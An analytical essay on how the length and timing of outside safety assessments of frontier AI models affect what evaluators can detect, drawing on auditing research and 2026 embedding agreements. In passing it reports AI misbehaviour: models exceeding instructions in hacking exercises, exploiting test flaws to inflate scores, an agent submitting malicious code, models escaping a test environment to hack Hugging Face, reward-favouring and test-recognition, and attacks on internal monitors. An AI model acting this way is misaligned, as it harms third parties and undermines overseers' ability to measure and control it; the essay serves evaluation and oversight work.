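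Models' success at hacking tasks also suggests that the rate isn't constant. AISI and the security company Irregular gave models larger budgets of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Going from 20 million tokens to 40 million therefore added only about as much as going from 10 million to 20 million, though it took twice as many extra tokens. Still, models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

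Finding flaws in a model differs from a model solving tasks, but a mixture of easy and hard cases would produce a similar pattern in both. If half of all flaws take an average of 2 days of testing to find and the other half take an average of 50, a 5-day window with 2 days of testing would reveal 63% of the easy flaws and 4% of the hard ones, or 34% overall. A 20-day window would reveal nearly all the easy flaws and 29% of the hard ones, or 64% overall.

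The short assessment does better here than in the simple model, but nearly all the flaws the assessors find are easy to find. The developer's own staff would probably have found many of them anyway, so the short window removes much of what an outside assessment could add.

### What zero failures can show

Evaluators often run the same kind of test many times and see no failures. If a model fails in a share p of runs, the chance of no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 3%, the chance of 100 clean runs is about 5%. A higher failure rate would make a clean record less likely, so 100 runs without a failure put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 3%, with 95% confidence. In general, the limit is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

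A short assessment with few runs therefore can't rule out a high failure rate. After 1,000 clean runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 failures in a million uses. The approximation behind this figure is too rough for very small numbers of runs, but the exact formula still works. If a model fails at a dangerous task in all six runs that METR gives each task, it might still succeed up to 39% of the time.

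The runs also have to be independent. Suppose an evaluator writes 10 scenarios and runs each one 30 times, with no failures. If the 300 runs were independent, they would suggest a failure rate of at most 1%. But if the model's behaviour depends mostly on the scenario, the evaluator has made only 10 independent observations, and as many as 26% of similar scenarios could still trigger a failure.

An upper limit on how often a model goes out of bounds applies only to the kind of test the evaluators ran. In AISI's simulated hacking exercise, the upper limit for GPT-6 Astra was about 1.3% when it was told not to use the internet, but it went out of bounds in 12% of runs without that instruction. Another 5,000 runs with the instruction would not have revealed the higher rate.

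AISI found that a model's performance can vary greatly even between areas of hacking, so a low score in one area doesn't establish that the model would be little help in another. Results carry over even less between different subjects. A thousand hacking tests with no concerning results put no limit on how often the model would help someone make a biological weapon.

### How effort changes the score

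Evaluators usually cap the number of tokens a model can use on each attempt. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the length of hacking task that leading models can complete 80% of the time. Raising the cap from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million increased the estimate from about 2 hours to about 14. Long tasks need more tokens, so a low cap cuts off the hardest ones first. If the score is still rising when the evaluators stop, AISI treats it as a lower bound on what the model can do.

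How much a larger compute budget raises a model's score depends heavily on the test. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models much larger budgets than usual. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, a tenfold increase raised scores by about 12 percentage points on average. On HealthBench, which tests medical advice, raising the budget more than 600-fold added only 0.3 points. Evaluators therefore have to test several budgets to see whether the score has levelled off, rather than add a standard correction to a score from a small budget.

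Better scaffolding can matter as much as a bigger budget. AISI's trends report describes two weeks of concentrated elicitation that raised one model's score on a set of hacking tasks by nearly 10 points. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on reproducing the results of scientific papers from their code. It scored 51% with one scaffold and 95% with another. An evaluator with time to try only the first would have badly underestimated the model.

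These studies varied computing and software rather than the number of days. A large token budget can fit into a short window if the developer's servers are fast enough, and an evaluator may already have good scaffolding built for an earlier model. But evaluators often discover that a budget was too small only when they see the results. METR checks for this after its runs finish, and a five-day window may leave no time to repeat them.

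### False alarms take time too

Too little checking can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4. The first results implied a time horizon of about 13 hours, but human reviewers found that the model had achieved some of its successes by exploiting flaws in the tests. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

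Scoring errors can also make a model look weaker than it is. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a bug that led METR to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%. Correcting only the surprisingly high scores would therefore bias an assessment towards finding the model safe.

A small error rate might be tolerable in a test that agents often fail, but it matters when the behaviour being tested for is rare. In *ProbeAgent* (2026), 3.1% of 940 recorded failures by AI agents came from the test setup rather than the agent. Suppose a model tries to sabotage its task in 1 run in 1,000, and faulty software makes it look as though it did so in another 3 runs. Three of every four apparent sabotage attempts would then be false, and only someone who read the transcripts could tell which.

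Even established tests need checking. Of 45 tasks in an existing benchmark, Nadgir and colleagues found errors in 15 and shortcuts in 20. They note that some faults appear only in particular runs, so a test that worked on the last model may fail on the next. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that one agent's instructions included examples from the test, a problem discovered only after the agent had been evaluated.

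Real alarms can take even longer to investigate. During one evaluation, AISI found that an agent had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. AISI stopped all related evaluations and ended every run within an hour of the alert. Over the following hours and days, staff reviewed all 122 runs using automated scans and expert reading. An evaluator with three days could lose most of the remaining tests to an incident like that.

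### Work that more people or computers can speed up

An evaluator with enough access to the developer's servers can do separate test runs at the same time, so 1,000 runs can take little longer than one. Reading the transcripts can also be divided among people. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* covers 6,390 transcripts, and many of the transcripts AISI generates are dozens of pages long. At ten minutes per transcript, one person would need about six months to read all 6,390, but 26 people would need about a week. CAISI judged it infeasible to check every transcript by hand for cheating, so it used AI models to help.

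Other work has to happen in order. Nobody can design an experiment to explain a strange result before seeing it, and in debugging, fixing one fault often reveals the next. A single long attempt at a task is also hard to split. McFadyen and colleagues found that dividing a fixed token budget among several shorter attempts helped most with questions that models answer without tools, and least with tasks such as programming, where each step builds on earlier ones.

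AISI has described testing in tiers, which also makes the work sequential. Quick automated tests come first. Only worrying or surprising results lead to one or two weeks of more manual work, and then to several weeks of expert probing or studies with human participants. An evaluator could start all the tiers at once, but might pay for expensive tests that turn out to be unnecessary. The tiers also depend on the quick tests not missing too much, which AISI listed as an open question.

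The 33% in the table for a doubled team in a 5-day window is therefore a best case. If half of the testing has to be done in sequence, a doubled team can do the equivalent of 2.7 days' testing in two days, which raises the chance of finding the flaw from 18% to only 23%. Even an unlimited number of staff could do only the equivalent of four days' testing, for a 33% chance. The original team could also reach 33% by finishing two of the three days of setup before the window opens.

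## Whether the evidence from auditing applies to AI assessments

Without direct measurements of AI evaluators, the case for worrying about short windows rests largely on an analogy with auditing. The argument has four premises:

1. Tight time lowers the quality of audits.
2. AI evaluators work under comparably tight time.
3. Whatever makes hurried auditors do worse work is also present in AI assessment.
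4. People who use an assessment can't see how much the hurry cost.

If all four are true, short windows produce assessments that are worse than they look. This claim goes further than saying that evaluators find fewer problems in three days than in thirty, which hardly needs evidence from auditors. Readers who know a test was brief can trust it less, but they will be misled by a brief test that looks like a full one.

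### What the audit research supports

A sceptic could accept all the research on auditors and still deny that it shows fixed deadlines lead to false records. The best causal evidence is about missed errors, and the surveys on false records are mostly about tight budgets.

A narrower version of the premise still holds despite this objection. Hurried auditors and patent examiners seem to miss more, and it is reasonable to expect the same of hurried AI evaluators. It is much less certain that the evaluators would hide what they left out.

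### Whether AI evaluators are as short of time

Time pressure is harder to measure in an AI assessment than in an audit, because it depends on how much work the job needs. An audit manager can judge whether a time budget is tight by comparing it with last year's hours, but an evaluator who has to find out whether a model is dangerous could use almost any amount of time. Three days might be far too little for a broad assessment and plenty for a narrow one. Evaluators can often choose the narrow one, whereas auditors normally have to give an opinion on the accounts as a whole.

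As a rough benchmark, METR needs one to two weeks or more to estimate a time horizon, but Apollo and AISI have sometimes had only three days to work. Brundage and colleagues think that limits on time and resources may be the biggest barrier to rigorous assessment. Several of them work for METR or Apollo, so they know the conditions firsthand but would also benefit from longer deadlines.

Embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's, may not have to finish by a launch date at all. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes two early examples. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer, METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, spent six days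 at OpenAI investigating how its models had escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The investigators could not run the model involved, and they had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

So the investigators at OpenAI were short of both access and capacity, even though no launch was approaching. Charnock and colleagues recommend making embedded assessments continuous, which would remove much of the deadline pressure. But their proposal excludes pre-release tests of the final checkpoint, because evaluators can usually do those without working inside the company. Launch dates constrain those tests the most, so the premise of deadline pressure would still hold for them.

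### How the incentives compare

Time pressure only creates an opportunity for shortcuts. Whether people take them, and whether they admit it, depends on what they stand to gain or lose. The table compares auditing with AI assessment, based mainly on Brundage and colleagues and on *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). The last column is a judgement about which job each feature leaves more exposed to hidden shortcuts.

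| Feature | Financial audit | Outside AI assessment | More exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed procedures | Professional standards and a written programme | Few, and evaluators largely choose their own tests | AI |
| Sign-off records | A signature for each step | No settled equivalent | Unclear |
| Who pays | The client | Donors, governments or the developer | Audit |
| Future access | The client can change auditors but still needs one | The developer can usually refuse any outside test | AI |
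| Careers | Staff gain from meeting budgets | Staff may want to work for developers, or to find problems | Unclear |
| Legal liability | Investors may sue over a missed problem | Little precedent, and developers may sue over criticism | AI |
| Outside inspection | A regulator inspects audit files | No comparable inspector | AI |
| Form of the conclusion | A standard opinion | Findings with caveats | Audit |

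The most direct objection to applying the research on premature sign-off to AI assessments is that they lack agreed procedures, and an evaluator can't falsely sign for a step that nobody required. But this lack also makes omissions harder to identify. If an audit programme lists 40 steps and the auditor has signed 38, the reviewer can see that two are missing. The reviewer of an AI assessment has no such list to show that the evaluator didn't read the transcripts.

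Standards can also slip without anyone noticing. Brundage and colleagues found that evaluators use different scoring rules and often don't state the criteria for passing or failing a model. An evaluator who would want five scenarios with more time may decide that two are enough and sincerely believe the work is complete. On the other hand, evaluators don't have a long checklist of boring steps that they might be tempted to sign for all at once. Brundage and colleagues suggest making lead evaluators sign their findings, since research on financial audits links a similar requirement to better results.

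Some AI evaluators look most independent in how they are funded. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments and, according to its donation page, can't take donations from employees of the leading AI companies. By contrast, the energy company Enron, which collapsed in an accounting scandal, paid its auditor about $25 million for audit work and $27 million for consulting. But independent funding can be scarce. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes philanthropic support as unpredictable and too small for a robust system of assessment. An evaluator who refuses developers' money may therefore have fewer staff and more time budget pressure than one who accepts it.

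An evaluator that refuses payment can still depend on the developer's goodwill. The law requires listed companies to be audited, so a company that dislikes its auditor must find another, but an AI developer can usually do without an evaluator. Brundage and colleagues argue that this puts implicit pressure on evaluators to avoid findings that might lose them access to future models. The same pressure could discourage evaluators from complaining about a short window or turning one down.

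METR publicly criticized Anthropic's risk report, which shows that evaluators who depend on a developer for access don't always withhold criticism. This example can't show how often other evaluators do withhold it, because the public can't see when a finding has been softened.

New laws may reduce this dependence. Kalkar and colleagues describe an Illinois law that will require large AI developers to have an annual outside audit from 2028. California has created a designation for organisations that verify AI systems, but doesn't require developers to use them. A compulsory annual audit would make it harder for a developer to refuse all scrutiny. But it could also bring some of the problems of financial auditing to AI assessment if assessors had to complete a fixed list of checks by a fixed date every year.

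Career incentives are harder to compare. *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, a series of forum posts, says that METR competes directly with AI developers for staff. Evaluators who may later apply to a developer have a reason not to annoy it. But many evaluators seem to choose the work because they worry about AI, which gives them a reason to look hard for problems.

Commitment of this kind may protect the quality of one assessment but harm the next, as it does when auditors work unpaid hours. Suppose a team gets three days for a job that needs six, works through three nights, and delivers good results without mentioning the extra work. The developer will conclude that three days is enough. This would be the equivalent in AI assessment of auditors under-reporting their time, and it seems more likely among dedicated evaluators than premature sign-off. There is no known study of whether it happens.

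Legal risk may push auditors and AI assessors in different directions. An audit firm has reason to fear lawsuits from investors who lost money because it missed something. Brundage and colleagues worry that a developer whose share price fell after an honest but unfavourable report could sue the AI assessor. Assessors usually have far less money than developers, so even a weak lawsuit could be frightening. An assessor worried mainly about such lawsuits has more reason to check its criticisms of a developer than its favourable findings.

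Outside inspection is another protection that AI assessment largely lacks. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the work of firms that audit listed companies. Inspection doesn't prevent careless work, since the board has repeatedly found auditors paying too little attention to detail. But with inspection, someone other than the client and the auditor may check the work.

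AI evaluators may face less pressure over their conclusions than auditors do. An auditor's standard opinion is either clean or not, and a client may fight hard over which it gets, whereas an evaluator can report a worrying result in one area and a reassuring one in another. Developers may also have less at stake in the result. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) examined 449 reports on leading AI models. For 154 of the 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk, it found no specific and proportionate public response from the developer. Developers may have fixed some of these problems without announcing it. But if findings rarely delay a launch, developers have less reason to press for favourable ones.

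The incentives in AI assessment seem more likely to lead assessors to run narrow tests and leave gaps unmentioned than to falsely record steps as completed. The research on missed errors therefore applies better to AI assessments than the surveys on premature sign-off do.

### Whether readers can see what evaluators left out

Auditors keep their working papers confidential, while AI evaluators often publish what they couldn't do, as Apollo and AISI have. These disclosures are the best reason to doubt that hurried AI assessments mislead people.

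Some guidance would make such disclosure routine. *Audit Cards* (2025) offers a reporting template covering the time, computing and money available, and the evaluator's access and conflicts of interest. ISED Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends as much transparency as possible, so that readers can judge an evaluation's quality and limits.

Practice often falls short of this. Brundage and colleagues found that developers' system cards frequently mention outside evaluators without explaining their methods, and sometimes without naming them. The well-known caveats come from evaluators who published them, so they don't show how many others had something to disclose and didn't.

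Even when a report states its time limit, readers still lack much of the information they need. Two teams may both have had three days, but one may have read every suspicious transcript and the other none. Readers may also expect too much of a careful report. Financial auditors promise only reasonable assurance, yet many people believe a clean audit guarantees there was no fraud.

The premise therefore holds for only some AI assessments. When evaluators list the steps they dropped, a short deadline weakens the result but doesn't make it deceptive.

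### Three cases

Suppose an evaluator plans 40 tests for sabotage, runs out of time after 20, finds nothing, and reports that it ran only half the planned tests. The evaluator is like an auditor who leaves a step unsigned and explains why. The assessment is weaker than planned, but the reader knows that. Apollo went further with Claude Opus 4.6 by declining to give a formal assessment.

Now suppose the evaluator runs the same 20 tests but reports only that it found "no evidence of danger". The statement is true, but readers may assume that the evaluator ran all 40 planned tests. If there is a 20% chance before testing that the model has a flaw that exactly one of the 40 tests would expose, clean results on all 40 would rule the flaw out. Clean results on 20 tests chosen at random would only lower the chance to about 11%. A reader who believes the evaluator ran all 40 will wrongly put it at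 zero.

This is close to premature sign-off, because the evaluator left planned work undone, didn't replace it, and let readers think the work was complete. It needn't involve dishonesty. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin et al., 2024) warns that an auditor may claim more in a favourable report than the testing justifies, because the auditor lacks either knowledge of the risks or the capacity to test them rigorously. If the evaluator never wrote down the 40 tests, it may not regard the missing 20 as an omission. No case has come to light among AI evaluators, but outsiders would find one hard to spot.

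Finally, suppose the evaluator reports the 20 missing tests prominently, but the developer announces only that "independent experts tested the model and found no sabotage". Users are misled just as badly, but the evaluator did nothing wrong. More time might not have helped, because even if the evaluator had run all 40 tests and written different caveats, the developer could have left those out too. The remedy is to give evaluators the right to publish their own conclusions and correct the developer's account. Evaluators who need the developer's approval to publish may not have that right.

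### Studies that could test the analogy

The cheapest study would be an anonymous survey of AI evaluators. Researchers could adapt Rhode's 1976 question and ask whether evaluators had ever presented a planned check as complete without finishing it, replacing it or noting the omission. Separate questions should cover unrecorded hours and whether the cause was too few staff hours or a fixed deadline.

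The main difficulty is the profession's small size. Brundage et al. estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on evaluating the safety of leading AI models. If the survey results gave each respondent's employer and seniority, others in the field could guess who had confessed.

One solution is to have each respondent secretly flip a coin, answer "yes" if it lands heads, and answer truthfully if it lands tails, so that no individual "yes" is an admission. If 60% say "yes", about 50% of all respondents did so because the coin landed heads. The other 10% come from the half who answered truthfully, so the true rate is about 20%. The coin flips make this estimate less precise. With 100 respondents, its margin of error would be about 19 percentage points either way.

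Preregistered test plans would provide better evidence, because they don't depend on confessions. Brundage and colleagues recommend that evaluators record their questions, measures and criteria for success before seeing any results, mainly to stop them from reinterpreting the results. A dated plan would also serve as something like an audit programme, which AI assessment lacks. Researchers could compare the plan with the work records and the final report, then count the steps that evaluators completed, replaced or openly dropped separately from those they silently dropped, since only the silent omissions would resemble premature sign-off.

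Evaluators would need to be able to amend the plan, since good testing often means following up surprises. A neutral organisation could hold the plan so that the developer doesn't see the tests in advance. The main weakness is that evaluators may plan less, or be more careful than usual, if they know someone will compare the two documents.

Neither design would show that lack of time caused the omissions. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning evaluation teams to short or long deadlines. Developers are unlikely to move launches for an experiment, but the teams could test models that are already public, or models in which researchers have planted known flaws. Planting flaws would also let the researchers count how many each team missed.

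Such an experiment would need about 30 assessments of each length for an 80% chance of detecting a difference, even if doubling the window raised the chance of finding a flaw from 18% to 50%, as in the earlier illustrative model. Established evaluation organisations are too few to supply 60 separate teams. Each team could instead assess several models, some in short windows and some in long ones, so that researchers could compare the same team's work under both conditions, as Frakes and Wasserman did with patent examiners.

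Researchers could also repeat real assessments after a model's release. To check an audit's quality, Brundage and colleagues suggest having a separate auditor redo it with the same access. A study of time pressure would need two new teams, one with the original number of days and one with several times as many, because any later team may do better by using newer methods or reading what others have found since. The developer would have to keep the original checkpoint available, since even a small update could remove a flaw that the first evaluators missed.

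These studies could support one part of the analogy with auditing and undermine another. For example, evaluators with short windows might find fewer planted flaws but report every test they had dropped. They would then resemble the hurried auditors in the experiments more than the auditors who admitted to premature sign-off.

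## When an assessment should start and how long it should last

Nobody has measured how many days an outside assessment of an AI model needs. The two documents that give a figure both give 20 business days, or four weeks.

Appendix 3.4 of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (models that can do many different kinds of task) treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluation methods and most systemic risks. The EU uses "systemic risks" to mean large-scale harms from the most capable models. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations published by the AI Evaluator Forum, treats the same minimum as often necessary for a substantially new system.

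Neither figure is a hard legal minimum. The code is voluntary, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), and developers that don't follow it can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The word "most" also leaves room for exceptions, since an automated question set may need only a few days. The code requires "appropriate" access and time, which can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, but Charnock and colleagues point out that it doesn't explain what these terms mean in practice. AEF-1 is voluntary too. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, cites early adoption by METR, SecureBio and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that evaluates AI models.

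The code began to matter more on 2 August 2026, when the European Commission gained the power to demand information from developers, get access to their models and order recalls. There seems to be no public count of developers that have met the 20-day figure since then, and the known cases fall short of it. Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra in September. SecureBio took 18 days, including 15 business days, to go from first access to GPT-6.2 Astra to its final report. These cases don't prove that OpenAI broke the code, because its own staff or other evaluators may have spent longer on the same risks.

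### What starts the clock

A 20-day minimum is of little use unless both sides agree when it starts. Suppose a developer sends an evaluator login details on a Monday, but the connection keeps failing until Thursday. The model supplied also lacks its final safety training, and the developer doesn't provide a version with that training until Wednesday of the second week. By the end of the fourth week, the evaluator has had login details for 20 business days, working access for 17, and a version close to the one the public will use for 13.

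If the assessment period starts at first access, a developer can technically comply by handing over login details early. Starting it at working access prevents this, but the two sides may disagree about what "working" means. They could settle this beforehand by agreeing on a small trial, such as 50 runs of a familiar task at a set speed, with the model's reasoning visible if the developer has promised it. By that standard, Apollo's three days with GPT-6 Astra would count as two, because it had fast access to a checkpoint with visible reasoning for only two of them.

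Access can also fail in the middle of an assessment. Extending the deadline by the working time lost would be better than extending it by the length of the outage, because a crash can also destroy work already done. If a three-day run crashes at the end of its second day and the servers are down for another day, the evaluator has lost three days. The extension would not apply if the evaluator's own software caused the failure.

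### Testing early or testing the final model

Evaluators who start early test a model that the developer is still changing, but if they wait for the final checkpoint, they may have only a few days to test it.

A model can change substantially before release. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that models can increasingly favour what a grader prefers over what users ask for as reinforcement learning continues, according to Apollo's announcement of its pilot. In reinforcement learning, a developer trains a model by rewarding the outputs that a grader scores highly. A test halfway through that training could make the model look more obedient than the released version. Models can also improve after an early test. OpenAI fixed GPT-6.2 Astra's weak refusals during SecureBio's assessment, so a report on the early variant alone would have been out of date by launch.

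Assessors may need to recheck every earlier result if the developer trains the model further. Financial auditors, by contrast, can safely do some of their testing before the year ends, because an October invoice doesn't change after they have checked it.

One compromise is to do the full assessment on an early checkpoint and a shorter check on the final one. If a developer expects to launch in eight weeks, the evaluators could spend four weeks on the best checkpoint available and the last week before launch on the final version. The second round can be much quicker because the evaluators have already written the scenarios, fixed the software and found prompts that work. They could repeat any tests that gave worrying or borderline results, along with a broad set of automated ones.

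Evaluators still need to do many runs in that last week. Suppose the early checkpoint misbehaves in 2% of runs and the final model in 6%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this increase, the evaluators need about 375 runs of each version. This is feasible in a week if the tests are automatic and the developer's servers are fast, but much harder if each run takes a day or an expert has to read every transcript.

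A final check built from old tests is also likely to miss new problems. If further training has made the model better at recognising tests, its behaviour may look better on scenarios that were effective tests a month earlier. The evaluators therefore need some of the last week for open-ended probing.

### Changes that should restart the clock

A short final check is adequate only if the model hasn't changed too much. Under the EU code, developers must repeat the full risk assessment if the conditions that made a risk acceptable no longer hold, or if the way the model is used or built into other systems changes substantially. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Appendix H* (2026) recommends immediately reassessing a criminal justice AI system if an update changes its core functions or decision logic, if someone applies it to a new population, or if it starts making systematic errors.

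AISI has described events that could prompt new tests over a model's life, including a model beating the previous best on general benchmarks, new tools or longer inputs, and outside advances that let users get more out of the same model. The table applies similar distinctions to changes made during an assessment. No source has tested the suggested responses in the table.

| Change during the assessment | Possible response |
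|---|---|
| More training makes the model clearly more capable | Restart the full assessment |
| The developer adds a tool, such as web search | Retest the abilities that the tool could increase |
| Outsiders release better agent software | Repeat the elicitation, then the tests it affects |
| The developer fixes a flaw the evaluators found | Repeat the tests that revealed it, and sample the others |
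| The developer changes only the servers | Confirm that a small set of results stays the same |

A stricter rule that restarted the assessment period after any change would discourage developers from fixing problems. If the updated versions of GPT-6.2 Astra that SecureBio received on 6 November had started a new 20-day window, that window would have lasted until 3 December, more than two weeks after the release. To avoid such a delay, a developer might prefer to leave a moderate flaw in place and promise to fix it after release. The fix would still need checking, because training a model to refuse one kind of request can change how it handles others.

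Brundage and colleagues would go further and state the conditions under which an assessment's conclusions stay valid. For example, a report might conclude that a model can't carry out a certain kind of attack as long as it has no internet access and a fixed compute limit. If the developer later lifted the limit, that conclusion would lapse automatically, without anyone having to show that the model had become dangerous.

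### Assessments that don't wait for a release

Brundage and colleagues warn that an assessment's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend matching the frequency of checks to how fast each thing changes. A company's safety culture and decision-making change slowly, so assessors can examine them in depth at intervals. New models and serious incidents would prompt separate reviews, and automated monitoring would track things that can change overnight, such as a developer's server configuration.

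The EU code has a similar division. Developers must run lighter evaluations at trigger points set in advance, based for example on elapsed time, training compute, or wider user access. If the results are worrying, they must do more. They must also review their overall safety framework at least once a year.

Apollo Research has a more basic objection to testing the final checkpoint, because some of the worst harm could happen before it exists. Developers use new models internally, often long before releasing them, and a misaligned model might run copies of itself without permission or tamper with the training of its successor. Apollo argues that final-checkpoint testing could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. If that is right, testers would have missed it even with 40 days before release instead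 of 3.

Apollo adds that many risks depend on the developer's procedures as much as on the model. An evaluator who has only the model can't learn whether the developer's monitors cover every internal use, or what staff do when a monitor raises an alarm. Models may also recognise that they are being tested. These are good reasons to start earlier and examine more, but a final test is still needed. Release gives many people their first chance to misuse the model, and they will be using the final version with its final safeguards.

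METR's assessment of four companies in February and March 2026 was a step towards the continuous approach. METR examined each company as a whole, including how it used and monitored AI internally, and designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, regardless of what the companies were releasing. It tentatively planned another for late 2026.

That freedom from launch dates came with weak commitments. Any company could quietly leave before approving the use of its private information, and METR wrote that its need for good working relationships influenced some of its judgement calls. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main conclusions. A launch date at least forces the developer to decide something while the evaluators are still involved. Without one, a company can postpone giving access, and the findings may arrive too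 late to matter, as METR's finding about Anthropic's July models did.

### The embedding agreements of 2026

Embedded evaluators are the most ambitious attempt to avoid last-minute testing. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR will publish its risk assessments, but Anthropic can require it to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture as evaluators.

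OpenAI made agreements with four assessors in November. The table draws on Transluce's announcement and on *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a post on the Substack thezvi that quotes the announcements from OpenAI and Apollo.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI, and whether anyone would detect it | Six staff for four months, with two public reports |
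| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, with a separate test of its monitors planned | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Six weeks from early December |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings, to help monitor and debug training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Six people working for four months have about 500 working days between them, far more than a team could fit into three days. Apollo can also examine training checkpoints and records of internal use, which a test of the final model would leave out.

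But these agreements differ widely in how much the evaluators can see. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce will be able to study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but argued that they fell short of a September pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators employee-level access.

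The Apollo pilot was in dispute by 4 December. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training" (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). Apollo had already said the terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Four months with such a narrow part of the evidence may not be enough to establish whether OpenAI's models work against OpenAI, however carefully Apollo uses the time.

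European rules may eventually require developers to give more access, at least to regulators. According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, the EU's draft procedures for evaluating general-purpose models would allow the Commission to access a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and to have every level of access a developer gives its own employees.

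### Whether embedding removes the deadline

Embedding evaluators inside a company removes one cause of haste, because they don't have to set up access and learn its systems in the last days before a launch. They can write tests while the model is still training and adjust them as it changes. An embedded team could also build on this work when it does the final check described earlier.

Transluce's pilot with OpenAI still has a deadline. It lasts six weeks, including the end-of-year holidays. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. If OpenAI took two weeks to answer an important request, a third of the pilot would have passed. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined, so readers should at least learn about refusals. A rule that extends the pilot when OpenAI answers slowly would protect the time Transluce has for the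 work. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, which would give Transluce a chance to return to unfinished questions.

Longer arrangements may bring new deadlines from inside the company, such as when training moves to its next stage, researchers want to start using a new model, or managers have to decide whether to continue a run. An embedded evaluator who wants to influence these decisions has to report before each one, which could mean five deadlines during development instead of one at the end. The developer still sets the dates, though each deadline may be easier to meet because the evaluator starts with more knowledge.

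The pressure may also be more personal for embedded evaluators than for outside ones, because they spend their days with the people whose work a bad finding would delay. The undue pressure that Boeing's safety representatives reported is a reason for concern, although Boeing employed them and could affect their careers directly. METR, Apollo and Transluce pay their own staff, which should give those evaluators more protection. No one has yet measured whether embedded AI evaluators feel this pressure or whether it affects their findings.

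In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks developers not to retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions and to let them speak to the company's board promptly and without filtering. It also asks that evaluators get the same access that senior employees have when doing comparable risk assessments. None of the letter's five conditions sets a minimum length for an embedded assessment, so an agreement could meet all five and still leave the evaluators too little time. The Forum describes the list as incomplete.

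Embedding also requires more specialists with each additional developer. Apollo Research argues that outside specialists in scheming can spread their research across several companies, which uses rare expertise better than having every developer build its own team. But it adds that this works only if outside assessment of training runs becomes normal. If only one company cooperates, its evaluators bear the whole cost of developing the methods.

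### What longer assessments cost

A 20-day minimum doesn't have to delay a release by 20 days. If a developer has a nearly final checkpoint five weeks before launch, evaluators can spend four of those weeks testing it while the developer finishes its other work. The minimum delays the release when training runs late or a material change restarts the 20-day period. That delay can hurt both a developer whose rivals are about to release something similar and people who would have benefited from the model. The FDA's drug reviews involved the same trade-off.

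Longer assessments also take up more of the developer's staff time. Charnock and colleagues note that employees have to oversee the evaluators and set up safeguards against leaks, and that the people who know how to do this may be busy, particularly just before a launch. They suggest appointing one person to coordinate each assessment and using standard terms to shorten negotiations. Standard terms would save the evaluators time too, if both sides sign them before the assessment period starts.

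The easiest delay to avoid is a long wait for a small update. Suppose a developer releases 12 updates a year, of which two are major. Giving every update 20 business days would take 240 days of assessment, almost a full working year, while giving the two major ones 20 days each and the others 3 days each would take 70.

Charnock and colleagues make a similar distinction for access. They suggest basic access may be enough for a minor update or a low-risk model, but assessors may need some view of the model's internals after a significant jump in ability, and full access after a step change. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considers outside assessment particularly valuable when a model is close to a dangerous level of ability or relies on a new kind of safeguard. A developer could use the same criteria to decide how long an assessment should last.

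The developer shouldn't decide alone whether an update is large enough to need a full assessment, because it has an obvious reason to call a large change small. Version numbers are no guide, since the developer chooses those too. The evaluators could instead run a quick set of automated tests on every update and ask for a full assessment if the scores rise by more than an agreed amount.

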